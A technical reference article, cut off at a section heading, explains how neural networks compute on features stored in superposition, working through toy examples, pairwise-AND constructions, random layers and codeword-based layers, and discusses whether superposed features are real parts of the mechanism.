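# Computation in superposition: how neural networks compute on compressed features, and whether those features are parts of the mechanism

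## Superposed features and what decompressing them would mean

Superposition is a way for an artificial neural network to represent more properties of its input than it has neurons, by giving the properties overlapping patterns of activity instead of a neuron each. A network computes in superposition when it works out new properties from old ones while the properties share neurons. The subject belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a trained network does from its weights and internal activity. It includes mathematical questions about how much a layer of a given size can hold and compute. It also includes the more philosophical question of whether a property with no neuron of its own is a working part of the network or only a way for people to describe the whole.

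### Neurons, features and directions

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer has a list of activations, one number per neuron. To compute a neuron's activation, the network multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. Most work on superposition uses ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Without a nonlinear step, any stack of layers would amount to one matrix multiplication.

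A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the text is in French". Its value is often 1 or 0, for present or absent. In the simplest arrangement, each feature has its own neuron. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found many such neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Some respond to curves at a particular angle, others to dog heads. They also found neurons that respond to several unrelated things, including one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In one middle layer, they traced a dedicated car neuron, activated by car windows at the top of its input area and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car feature was spread over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition and suggested that it lets the network use fewer neurons and does little harm as long as cars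 and dogs do not appear together.

If a feature is not a neuron, it has to be something else, and the usual answer is a direction. The activations of a layer with n neurons are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. Each feature k has a vector φₖ in that space, and when several features are active their vectors add up:

a(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + … + fₘ(x)φₘ

Here a(x) is the list of activations on input x, fₖ(x) is the value of feature k, and m is the number of features. A feature with a neuron to itself is the special case where φₖ points along one axis.

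*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) developed this into the superposition hypothesis in its now familiar form. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A network that tolerates a little overlap can therefore hold far more features than it has neurons. The paper describes such a network as "noisily simulating" a larger one in which every feature would have its own neuron. It presents the idea as a descendant of older ones, including compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics concerned with recovering a long list of mostly zero values from a short list of measurements.

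### Three features in a plane

The smallest interesting case has two neurons and three features (n = 2, m = 3). Let the features be "the text is in French", "the text contains code" and "the text mentions a bridge", and let their vectors have length 1 and point 120° apart:

φ₁ = (1, 0), φ₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), φ₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The layer applies no ReLU of its own, so its values can be negative. (Elhage and colleagues use "neuron" only for units that do have such a function, but the distinction doesn't matter here.) Neither neuron corresponds to a single feature. The value of the first neuron changes with all three features.

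We read a feature by taking the dot product of its direction with the activations, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The dot product of a length-1 direction with itself is 1, and with another length-1 direction 120° away it is −1/2.

| Active features | Activations | Readings (French, code, bridge) | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
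| French | φ₁ | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and code | φ₁ + φ₂ | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The unwanted −1/2s are interference, which is error in the reading of one feature caused by another active feature with an overlapping direction. With one feature active, all the interference is negative, and a ReLU removes it completely. With two active, the ReLU still picks out the right pair, but at half strength. With all three active, the vectors cancel and the layer looks exactly as it does on an empty input. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey that works through the same triangle, notes that no decoder can therefore tell the two inputs apart.

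So the scheme depends on sparsity, meaning that at most a small number s of features are active on any one input. Suppose each of the three features is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Then about 3 inputs in 100 contain at least one feature, and only about 3 in 10,000 contain two or more. The readings are therefore wrong on about 1 in 100 of the inputs that contain any of the features.

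Training produces arrangements like this without anyone designing them. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always active, the network represented the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

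Real language models also seem to be sparse, as far as anyone can measure. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to look for feature directions in the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Their longest list had about 34 million entries, one of which responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on each token (a word or piece of a word). This figure is partly a product of the method, because sparse autoencoders are trained to use few directions at a time.

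### Reading a value, or only telling two cases apart

A read-off vector for a feature is a vector whose dot product with the activations gives the feature's approximate value. In the triangle, each feature's own direction served as its read-off vector, which is the simplest choice but often not the best one.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, make the requirement exact. Features are ε-linearly represented if each feature k has a read-off vector rₖ such that

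|rₖ · a(x) − fₖ(x)| < ε

on every admissible input x, where admissible usually means that at most s features are active. They let the read-off include a constant term. The bound covers the worst input, so a good average is not enough.

In the triangle, the smallest achievable ε depends on s. With at most one active feature, reading along a feature's own direction gives errors as large as 1/2, because an absent feature has a reading of −1/2 when another is active. Multiplying the reading by 2/3 and adding 1/6 reduces the largest error to 1/6, since the result is 5/6 for a present feature and 1/6 or −1/6 for an absent one. With up to two active features, the smallest achievable ε is 1/3. With up to three, ε cannot be below 1/2, because the full input and the empty one give the same reading.

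A weaker and more common standard is linear separability. A feature is linearly separable if some vector gives a higher reading on every input where the feature is present than on any input where it is absent. The gap between these readings can be as small as you like, so an outside observer can sort inputs by whether the feature is present, but the next layer of the network may not be able to use it.

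For example, suppose the readings for two features each range from 0 to 0.49 when the feature is absent and from 0.51 to 1 when it is present, so both features are separable. The natural way to detect that both are present is a neuron that adds the two readings and subtracts 1. Its value can be as low as 0.02 when both are present and as high as 0.49 when only one is, so it can respond more strongly to the wrong case. With an ε-linear representation, the same neuron gives at least 1 − 2ε when both features are present and at most 2ε when one is missing, which puts the cases in the right order whenever ε is below 1/4. Hänni and colleagues prove that for some pairs of separable features, no layer of ReLU neurons can make "both present" separable, which is why they build their theory of computation on the stricter ε-linear definition.

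### Storing and computing

The discussion so far covers storing values and reading them back. A layer that computes has to produce a feature that was not already in the sum.

A single neuron can compute the feature "the text is in French and contains code" from clean values x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. The same neuron fails on the cleaned readings from the table. French with code gives 1/2 + 1/2 − 1 = 0, and French alone gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so the output is the same in both cases even though the stored readings indicate the right features.

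A neuron with different weights succeeds by computing ReLU(2r₁ + 2r₂ − 1), where r₁ and r₂ are the raw French and code readings, before any ReLU. On French with code, it gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. On French alone, the code reading is −1/2, so it gives 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. The neuron is correct on every input with at most two active features because it uses the negative interference in the readings. Applying a ReLU to the readings first would remove that interference, so a step that improves storage can spoil a computation.

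A layer computes in superposition when it computes more nonlinear functions of the features than it has neurons, by sharing neurons among the functions. Giving each pair of features its own neuron doesn't meet this definition, and it takes 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. Hänni and colleagues showed that far fewer neurons are enough if the functions share them. They describe earlier theory as mostly about superposition at bottlenecks, where a network only passes information along, although Elhage and colleagues had already trained a small network that computed absolute values with shared neurons.

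### Three ways to process compressed features

Does a network have to unpack features in superposition before it can do something useful with them? "Unpack" can mean more than one thing, so it helps to separate three cases. The distinction and its names are this reference's own.

In explicit decompression, the simplest kind, the network has a layer in which each feature has its own unit. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues ends in such a layer. The model computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where x lists the m feature values, the matrix W compresses them into n dimensions, its transpose Wᵀ takes the dot product with every feature direction, and b is the bias. In the triangle example, the model expands two numbers into three, and the last column of the table lists the values of the three output units. One of these units holds the value of "code". A sparse autoencoder also gives each feature its own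 unit, but researchers attach it from outside, so its existence does not show that the language model itself ever decompresses the features.

In implicit decompression, one can describe the weights as reading features off and writing something back, but no layer holds the separate feature values. For example, the formula for the French code neuron can be written in terms of a French reading and a code reading, but the network computes neither. Both readings are dot products with the same activations, so their weights combine into a single vector, 2φ₁ + 2φ₂ = (1, √3). The neuron just adds its first input to √3 times its second, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. Hänni and colleagues combine weights in the same way on a large scale. They design one matrix that reads off all m features and another that feeds clean feature values to the neurons, then put only the product of the two into the network.

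A holistic operation acts on the compressed vector as a whole, without reading off its constituents. For example, rotating the plane of the triangle by 120° turns French into code, code into bridge and bridge into French for any combination of active features, and the rotation can be specified without referring to any of them. Philosophers and cognitive scientists argued about such operations long before the current work on superposition. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, contrasts localist networks, with one node per concept, with distributed ones, where a concept is a pattern over many nodes. Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin had claimed that distributed representations either cannot support systematic operations or merely implement ordinary symbol processing in another form. Chalmers answered with experiments in which a network operated on the distributed patterns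 directly. In his account, the pattern for a concept could change with its context, whereas a superposed feature usually keeps the same direction on every input.

The line between implicit decompression and a holistic operation is not sharp. The rotation can also be described as reading each of the three features, multiplying each reading by two thirds, and writing the result along the next feature's direction. These three steps add up to exactly the rotation matrix. Similarly, because the three directions sum to zero, the French-code neuron's weights, (1, √3), are also −2φ₃. The neuron can therefore be described either as adding up French and code or as reading "bridge" with a negative sign, and its two weights give no reason to prefer one description over the other.

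### Whether the feature is a part

If no neuron is dedicated to a feature, it is unclear whether the feature is a working part of the network or only our way of describing the whole. In 2020, Olah and colleagues claimed that features are "the fundamental unit of neural networks", though they presented this as speculative and worth stating boldly even if it turned out to be false. The opposite view has a precedent in the philosophy of science, in the idea of integrated systems, whose components interact so closely that nobody can assign functions to them one at a time.

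Explicit decompression would make it fairly easy to identify features as parts of the mechanism, since a unit with one job is about as good a candidate for a part as a network can have. The other two cases are harder, and being able to read a feature does not settle them. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features in six levels, and a decoder that recovers the value from the activations supports only the second, accessibility. To show that the network uses the feature, researchers must intervene on it and see the behaviour change through the route that the explanation names. The top level also requires the account to predict the results of interventions it was not fitted to.

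Templeton and colleagues turned individual features in Claude 3 Sonnet up or down, and what the model wrote changed in ways that matched the labels they had given those features. This is good evidence that the directions matter to the output, but they also wrote that they lacked rigorous methods for checking whether their features faithfully capture the model's computations. The triangle shows how steering can work without settling that question. Pushing the activations along −φ₃ makes the French-code neuron respond more strongly. An explanation in terms of "bridge" and one in terms of French and code predict this equally well, because −φ₃ equals φ₁ + φ₂.

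## Computing every pairwise AND with shared neurons

The French-code neuron in the previous section computes one AND. In the universal AND task, a single layer has to make the AND of every pair of features readable at once. The layer has n ReLU neurons, and its input has m Boolean features, at most s of which are active at a time. Each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs needs a read-off vector that gives the pair's AND to within ε. The goal is to use as few neurons as possible.

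Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni (2024) posed the task in a set of research notes, *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*. They chose AND because every Boolean function is a weighted sum of ANDs, and because plausible features, such as a car detector that needs both windows and wheels, have this form. Hänni and colleagues turned the first part of the notes into a paper with proofs.

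The read-off vectors stand in for whatever uses the layer's results next. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, takes this to be a linear probe or later layers that need many of the ANDs. The vectors are not part of the layer itself. Stacked together, they would form another layer with one unit per pair, and Vaintrob and colleagues stress that they don't claim any practical network contains such a layer.

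The naive solution uses one neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), for each pair. It works no matter how many features are active, but the number of neurons grows with the square of m.

### Giving each neuron a random subset of the features

The cheaper construction has three steps.

1. For each neuron and each feature, set the weight to 1 with probability p and to 0 otherwise. Each neuron then receives a random subset of the features.
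2. Set every bias to −1. A neuron with t active features in its subset outputs ReLU(t − 1), so it stays at zero until at least two of them are active.
3. To read the AND of two features, take all the neurons that have both features in their subsets and average their activations.

Each neuron is shared by many pairs. A neuron with French, code and 98 other features in its subset is used to read off 4,950 pairs, so its firing alone doesn't show which pair is active. Averaging over the neurons that include both French and code works because their subsets have little else in common. All of these neurons fire when French and code are both active, but when some other pair is active, only the few that also include that pair fire.

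With 1,000 features, 10,000 neurons and p = 0.1, each neuron has about 100 features in its subset, and each pair of features shares about 100 neurons. The layer has to supply 499,500 ANDs, or about 50 per neuron. In this example, only the French, code and bridge features are active.

For French and code, both members are active, so every shared neuron outputs at least 1. About a tenth of these neurons also receive bridge and output 2, so the expected reading is 1.1. For French and an inactive feature such as "mentions a dog", each shared neuron receives 1 from French, which only cancels the bias. Code and bridge each add 1 to the neuron's output if it receives them, so the expected reading is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. For a pair with neither member active, a shared neuron fires only if it receives at least two of the three active features, which happens in 2.8% of cases. The expected reading is about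 0.03.

A threshold at 1/2 reliably separates these values. With about 100 neurons in the average, the reading for a half-present pair is around 0.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so it rarely gets near 0.5. The reading for a fully present pair can't fall below 1, because errors in this construction only increase it.

Errors become more likely as more features are active, because each additional feature adds 0.1 to the expected reading of every half-present pair while the threshold stays fixed. The last column of the table gives the expected number of wrong answers per input among the 499,500 pairs, averaged over random wirings.

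| Active features | Both members active | One active | Neither active | Wrong answers per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.03 | about 0.00001 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | about 1 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.09 | over 200 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.13 | nearly 3,000 |

Almost all the wrong answers are false alarms from half-present pairs. A present pair never reads below 1, so a threshold of 0.95 would make errors rare again with six active features, but it would leave almost no margin for other noise. Even this threshold would stop working by eleven active features, when the expected reading of a half-present pair reaches 1, the same as that of a fully present pair when nothing else is active.

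An ε-linear representation would also have to work on every input, including the worst. There are about 166 million ways to choose three active features out of 1,000. At the error rate in the first row, between 1,000 and 2,000 of those combinations would still produce a false alarm.

### How wide the layer has to be

The value of p must be large enough that every pair shares some neurons, but small enough that few of those neurons receive a third active feature. *Computation in Superposition*, an unsigned summary of the mathematics on the note-sharing site HackMD, derives both limits. A given pair shares np² neurons on average, and the chance that it shares none is about exp(−np²). Covering every pair therefore requires p to exceed roughly √(2 ln m / n), and keeping the noise small requires p to be well below 1/s. In the example, these limits are 0.037 and 0.33, and p = 0.1 lies between them.

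Hänni and colleagues set p = (log m)²/√n. Each pair then shares about (log m)⁴ neurons, and a third feature reaches a fraction p of them. The error comes from three cases:

- If both members are active, up to s − 2 other active features each add about p to the reading.
- If one member is active, up to s − 1 others each add about p. A cautious bound on the error is of order s²(log m)²/√n.
- If neither is active, a shared neuron must receive two other active features before it fires, so the error is of order p² instead of p. The corresponding bound is s³(log m)⁴/n.

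For fixed s, all of these are at most of order (log m)⁴/√n. Setting this bound equal to ε and solving for n gives a width of order (log m)⁸/ε². The paper writes this as Õ(1/ε²), where the tilde means that powers of log m are omitted. Each feature must have its own input coordinate.

This is remarkable for very large m, since the number of pairs grows as m² and the width grows only as a power of log m. But the hidden factor is very large at realistic sizes. For 1,000 features, (log m)⁸ is about 5.2 million, ten times the number of pairs, so the naive solution needs far fewer neurons. For 10,000 features, the factor and the number of pairs are both about 50 million. If ε is 1/4 and the unstated constant is 1, the construction needs as many neurons as the naive solution at about 100,000 features.

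Part of this comes from choices that make the proof simple. Using (log m)⁴ in place of (log m)⁸ would already satisfy the bounds in the list. The formula for p also fails at small sizes. A reader of the original notes pointed out that with 100 features and 100 neurons it gives 2.12, which is not a valid probability. With 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons it gives 0.48, and a half-present pair would then read about 0.95 with only three features active. The worked example avoids this by choosing p directly and accepting occasional errors.

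Sometimes no value of p works. *Computation in Superposition* considers figures based on Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, an earlier sparse-autoencoder study of a small language model. With about 4,000 features, 10 to 20 of them active, and 500 neurons, p must be above 0.18 to cover every pair but well below 0.05 to 0.1 to keep the noise down. At p = 0.03, only 36% of the pairs share any neuron.

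### When the inputs are already in superposition

So far each feature has had its own input coordinate. The construction also works on superposed inputs, with one change. Each neuron's weight vector is now the sum of 100 feature directions, so the neuron receives the sum of 100 noisy readings instead of 100 clean feature values.

This takes more neurons because inactive features now add noise. Two random directions in n dimensions have a dot product of about 1/√n, so each inactive feature contributes a small random number instead of zero. A neuron with mp features in its subset adds up mp such numbers. Since their signs are random, the total grows as the square root of their number, to about √(mp/n). Once this is comparable to 1, neurons fire when none of their features is active. To prevent that, a neuron can have at most about n features in its subset, which means p < n/m.

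But p can't be smaller than about 1/√n, or some pairs will share no neurons. The two conditions are compatible only if m is below about n^(3/2), so the width must be at least about m^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. The abstract of Hänni and colleagues' paper gives this figure, but the theorem in the body gives a smaller width, Õ(√m/ε²), with a remark that carefully tracking the errors leads to √m. For a million features, √m is 1,000 neurons and m^(2/3) is 10,000, before the hidden factors. The count above supports the abstract's figure for this construction, but the theorem on random layers below shows that a different choice of weights does better than either.

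Sharing neurons is why superposed inputs need such a long stored vector. If each pair has its own neuron, that neuron adds only two readings, and the vector can be short. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculated how short it can be with random feature directions and one threshold unit per pair. With the threshold halfway between one active member and two, the expected number of wrong ANDs goes to zero once the vector has more than about 16·s·log m dimensions. Half as many dimensions are enough for the probability that every AND is correct to approach 1.

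The two figures differ because every pair that includes French uses the same reading of French, so one bad reading makes many ANDs wrong at once. Even if bad readings are rare, they can keep the average number of errors high. Moving the threshold closer to two active members reduces the figures to 4·s·log m and 2·s·log m, because absent pairs far outnumber present ones and need more of the margin. These constants hold in the limit of many features, when s grows more slowly than any power of m.

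The m^(2/3) limit also prevents a simple form of chaining. If a layer of width n starts with n features and computes all their ANDs, it produces about n²/2 new features. A second layer of the same width can handle only about n^(3/2) features, so it can't compute all the ANDs of the new ones. Vaintrob and colleagues therefore modify the construction to compute only a chosen list of ANDs. For each pair on the list, they pick a small random set of neurons and add both features to those neurons' subsets. Pairs off the list aren't guaranteed to share neurons, which keeps the subsets small. A layer can then compute about n² chosen ANDs, roughly one per weight, even when there are far more input features than that. This is close to the limit that Adler and Shavit prove for a broad class of tasks in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, where computing m′ outputs takes at least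 on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons.

### Whether the layer has really computed the ANDs

A linear read-off can approximate the AND of two features before the layer computes anything. Adding the two feature values, halving the sum and subtracting 1/4 gives 3/4 when both are active, 1/4 when one is and −1/4 when neither is, which is always within 1/4 of the right answer. Vaintrob and colleagues acknowledge this, but they note that no linear read-off can guarantee an error smaller than 1/4, so the layer uses neurons to reduce it further.

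An error of 1/4 is too large for later layers to compute with reliably. Suppose a later layer needs the number of true statements among "x₁ and x₂" and "x₃ and x₄". Adding the two linear estimates gives (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/2 − 1/2. Pairing x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄ gives the same expression, so the sum loses the information about which features were paired. The worked example improves on the linear estimate, but not dramatically. With up to three active features, its expected readings are off by as much as 0.2. Subtracting 0.1 from every reading reduces the largest average error to 0.1.

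A second objection is that the layer computes something other than ANDs. Each neuron outputs how far the number of active features in its subset exceeds one. This describes the layer completely without mentioning any particular AND, and it is the shorter description. In the example, it takes 10,000 lists of about 100 features, whereas listing the neurons behind every AND takes 499,500 lists of about 100 neurons. Vaintrob and colleagues concede that the neuron-by-neuron description would be the right one if each subset formed a natural family, such as a set of properties any two of which are enough to identify a dog, and if later layers used the neurons' outputs directly. They prefer the description in terms of ANDs when the subsets look arbitrary and later layers read off the ANDs of particular pairs. On this view, whether the layer "computes French-and-code" depends partly on the layers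 after it.

### Random layers that nobody has trained

The random subsets above still require someone to choose p and set the biases, but Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer can compute the ANDs without these choices. Their layer has no biases, and its weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero, much like those of a network before training. If the layer has Õ(1/ε²) neurons, then except with negligible probability, every pairwise AND has a read-off vector that is accurate to within ε on all inputs with at most s active features.

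The idea is easiest to see for neurons that square their input instead of applying a ReLU. If a neuron has weights wₖ and wₗ from features k and l, and both features are active, the square contains the cross term 2wₖwₗ. Multiplying each neuron's activation by its wₖwₗ turns this term into 2wₖ²wₗ², which is never negative. The other terms are as often positive as negative after the multiplication, so they average out to zero over many neurons. If either feature is inactive, the cross term is absent and the whole average is close to zero. The products wₖwₗ, one per neuron, therefore form a read-off vector for the AND.

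For ReLU neurons, the proof uses only the signs of the weights. The read-off vector's entry for a neuron is +η if the neuron's weights from k and l have the same sign, and −η if they have opposite signs, where η is a scaling constant.

If feature k is inactive, its weight has no effect on any neuron's activation, so the weight's random sign is independent of the activation. About half the neurons' activations are added and half are subtracted, so the total is close to zero. The same holds if l is inactive.

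Now suppose both are active. If a neuron's two weights have the same sign, they push its input far up or far down, while weights with opposite signs partly cancel. A ReLU sets negative inputs to zero and keeps positive ones, so the neurons with matching signs have a higher average activation. If only k and l are active and the weights have standard deviation 1, the averages are about 0.80 for matching signs and 0.33 for opposite ones. Subtracting the opposite-sign group's activations from the matching-sign group's leaves a positive total, which the constant η scales to 1.

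This works surprisingly well at the size of the earlier example. With 10,000 neurons and exactly three active features, readings are close to 1 for present pairs and close to 0 for all others, with a typical error of about 0.07. Half-present pairs no longer have a systematic upward error. The weakness is that the right scale, η, depends on how many features are active, because other active features reduce the difference between the two groups of neurons. A read-off scaled for three active features gives a present pair about 1.4 when only two are active and about 0.65 when six are.

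For this reason, the detailed version of the theorem assumes that all input vectors have nearly the same length, which roughly fixes the number of active features. Hänni and colleagues remove the assumption by adding two layers that bring every input to a standard length. They say they designed these layers for the proof, and they don't suggest that trained networks contain anything like them.

The random layer also handles superposed inputs much better than the subset construction, in which each neuron reads many inactive features and collects interference from all of them. The random matrix turns the stored vector for each active feature into a fresh list of random weights, without reading off any features first. Inactive features contribute nothing because their directions aren't in the sum. In the corollary, both the inputs and the layer have n dimensions, exactly s features are active,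 and m can be any fixed power of n. All pairwise ANDs are then readable with an error of order 1/√n, up to logarithms. The m^(2/3) requirement therefore comes from reading features off before combining them, not from the task itself.

Experiments offer a little support. In a reply below their original notes, the team say they trained small networks on the task, then replaced the first layer with new random weights, froze it and trained only the read-off. With 100 inputs and 100 neurons, the errors were about as small as when the whole network was trained. They called the evidence weak because they weren't sure how small the error had to be to count as having learned the task. Networks with all their weights trained also don't seem to arrive at the sparse random subsets. *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* reports a learned circuit in which every neuron contributes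 to every output.

If ANDs are readable in untrained layers, training doesn't have to create them. A later layer only has to learn a read-off vector for each AND it needs. A successful probe for an AND would then also be poor evidence that the network uses it, which matters for the language-model results discussed later.

### ANDs of more features, and small circuits

The random-subset construction extends to ANDs of r features with two changes. First, the bias becomes −(r − 1), so a neuron fires only when at least r features in its subset are active. Second, p must be larger, because a group of r features shares np^r neurons on average, and this number shrinks quickly as r grows. Hänni and colleagues use p = (log m)²/n^(1/r), and the width needed for fixed r is again Õ(1/ε²).

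With 10,000 neurons and 1,000 features, setting p to about 0.215 gives every triple about 100 shared neurons. The layer then makes about 166 million three-way ANDs readable. The higher p also adds noise. If two members of a triple are active along with one unrelated feature, the expected reading is 0.22, and each further unrelated feature adds another 0.22. As r increases, p gets closer to 1 and fewer features can safely be active.

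A layer with bias −1 can also supply three-way ANDs through the right read-off. *Computation in Superposition* gives the formula. Let E₁₂ be the average activation of the neurons shared by features 1 and 2, and let E₁₂₃ be the average for the neurons shared by all three. Then

AND₁₂₃ ≈ E₁₂ + E₁₃ + E₂₃ − E₁₂₃

If all three features are active, the neurons behind E₁₂₃ output 2, and the formula gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. If only features 1 and 2 are active, it gives 1 + 0 + 0 − 1 = 0. The layer still needs enough neurons that receive all three features, but the running example, with p = 0.1, has only about ten per triple.

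Combining ANDs of several sizes gives other Boolean functions. For example, "exactly one of French and code" is x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ AND x₂), so its read-off vector combines those of the two features and their AND. Hänni and colleagues use this to show that a single layer can make the outputs of any shallow Boolean circuit readable, as long as only a few values are active at each stage. In a circuit of depth L built from two-input gates, each output depends on at most 2^L inputs. The proof therefore places groups of neurons for ANDs of two to 2^L inputs side by side and combines their read-offs.

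The number of groups doubles with each extra level of the circuit, and the errors in the ANDs add up when the ANDs are summed. Even a depth-two circuit that checks whether an odd number of four features are active has coefficients whose absolute values sum to 40, so an error of ε in each term can become an error of 40ε in the result. Longer computations have to be spread over several layers, which is practical only if something removes the noise between layers.

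## Matrices that read features and rewrite them in one step

The one-layer constructions above leave the ANDs readable, but in a network with several layers, each layer must also pass on its results in a form that the next layer can take as input. Adler and Shavit designed layers that do this, with both inputs and outputs in superposition. Every matrix in the finished network has only as many rows and columns as there are neurons. They first design the layer as if each feature had its own unit, then multiply the matrices together so that those units disappear.

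### A code and its approximate inverse

Each feature gets a codeword, a small random set of neurons. The compression matrix C has a row for each of the n neurons and a column for each of the m features. An entry is 1 if the neuron belongs to the feature's codeword and 0 otherwise. Adler and Shavit set each entry to 1 with a probability of order (log m)/n, so a codeword has on the order of log m neurons. If y is the vector of feature values, the stored vector is x = Cy.

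The decompression matrix D reads a feature by averaging the activations over that feature's codeword. It is the transpose of C, with each row divided by its number of 1s.

The product DC shows how much each feature contributes to the reading of every other feature. Its diagonal entries are exactly 1. The entry for two different features is the fraction of one codeword's neurons that the two codewords share, which is usually 0.

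For example, with a million features, 100,000 neurons and codewords of 20 neurons, two codewords share 0.004 neurons on average. If only French is active, its reading is 1, about 4,000 other features have readings of 1/20, and the rest have readings of 0. Each entry of DC is therefore close to the corresponding entry of the identity matrix, but the small errors add up to about 200 across all the readings.

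### Permuting features in storage

The simplest thing to do with stored features is to rearrange them, so that the value of French moves to code, the value of code to bridge, and so on. For separate values, a permutation matrix P does this. For stored values, one can read them, permute them and store them again, which gives CPDx. Since D reads the true values plus some error ε, the result is

CPDx = CPy + CPε

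The first term is the correct answer encoded in the right code. The matrices D, P and C are large, but the network contains only their product, which is n × n.

In the example, each neuron belongs to about 200 codewords, so it receives about 200 of the permuted readings. With one active feature and a randomly chosen permutation, the errors in those readings add about 0.04 to each neuron on average, so the 20 neurons that should be on receive about 1.04. Rounding then restores a clean codeword. Adler and Shavit build the rounding from two ordinary ReLU steps per neuron, which together turn anything below 1/4 into 0 and anything above 3/4 into 1.

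The average error is m times the square of the codeword size, divided by n². With 20,000 neurons instead of 100,000, the error would be 1, as large as the signal. This is why the method needs a width of at least order √m log m.

Sometimes the error cancels exactly. In the triangle from the first section, the columns of C are the three directions φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃, and D is two thirds of the transpose of C. Here DC is not close to the identity at all:

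| Active feature | French reading | Code reading | Bridge reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Code | −1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Bridge | −1/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 |

Every reading is too low by 1/3. Permuting three equal errors changes nothing, and storing them again gives −1/3 times φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃, which is zero. So CPD is exact. For the permutation that moves French to code, code to bridge and bridge to French, it works out as

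CPD = [ −1/2  −√3/2 ; √3/2  −1/2 ]

with the semicolon separating the two rows. This is the 120° rotation from the first section. It takes French with code, (1/2, √3/2), to (−1, 0), which is code with bridge. Three features have moved, and no step held more than two numbers. The other orderings of the three features are exact too, since exchanging two corners of the triangle is a reflection.

This can fail when four features form a cross. Let French be (1, 0), code (0, 1), bridge (−1, 0) and dog (0, −1), and suppose we want to exchange French and code while leaving bridge and dog alone. No matrix can do this, because a linear map that takes (1, 0) to (0, 1) also takes (−1, 0) to (0, −1), so moving French to code's place also moves bridge to dog's place.

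The read-permute-store recipe, with D equal to half the transpose of C, gives a matrix with 1/2 in all four positions. It moves both French and code to (1/2, 1/2), and both bridge and dog to (−1/2, −1/2). Each result is about 0.71 from the right point, and no linear map has a smaller worst-case error. Rounding afterwards can't recover the right points, because French and code have become the same point.

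The two cases differ in which combinations of features cancel in storage. In the triangle, only equal amounts of all three features cancel, and they still cancel after any permutation. In the cross, French and bridge cancel, but the exchange would turn them into code and bridge, which do not. A random code over many neurons also has many combinations that cancel before a permutation but not after it, so its permutations are almost never exact. Rounding still works because the error is spread thinly over all the neurons, while the signal is concentrated on 20 of them.

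### The AND layer, term by term

To compute ANDs, Adler and Shavit put a nonlinear step between two matrices of this kind. The layer turns the stored input x₀ into the stored output x₁:

x₁ = ReLU(C₁′D₁ ReLU(C₀D₀x₀ + b))

From right to left, the terms do the following:

- **D₀** reads the m input features by averaging over their codewords.
- **C₀** sends each reading to the neurons where it will be needed. Every AND on the list of m′ outputs has a random codeword of its own, and each input writes to the codewords of all the ANDs it belongs to.
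- **b** subtracts 1 from every neuron.
- **The inner ReLU** leaves a neuron on only if it received two active inputs.
- **D₁** reads the m′ ANDs by averaging over their codewords.
- **C₁′** writes each of these readings to a new random codeword.
- **The outer ReLU** removes the remaining noise.

Suppose the list includes "French and code" and "French and bridge". When French and code are active but bridge is not, the neurons in the codeword for "French and code" receive 1 from each active feature, and the bias of −1 lowers the total from 2 to 1. The neurons for "French and bridge" receive 1 from French alone, which the bias lowers to 0.

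Without interference, the input to those neurons' ReLUs is exactly zero, so any positive interference would pass through. Both ReLUs in the formula therefore stand for the rounding operation described earlier.

D₁ and C₁′ are useful even though the layer already holds the ANDs in superposition after the inner ReLU. Some neurons fire because codewords of *different* ANDs happen to overlap, and averaging dilutes the effect of these neurons. The new codewords also don't depend on which inputs shared an AND, so the next layer can process its input as an ordinary random code.

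The proof assumes that at most two inputs are active, and the overhead of extending it to more grows exponentially with their number. A random draw of the codewords can also fail, so Adler and Shavit test the network on every pair of inputs and draw again if any answer is wrong. The network they keep therefore makes no errors on the inputs it was built for. It needs on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons, close to the lower bound they prove.

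### Channels for outputs and channels for inputs

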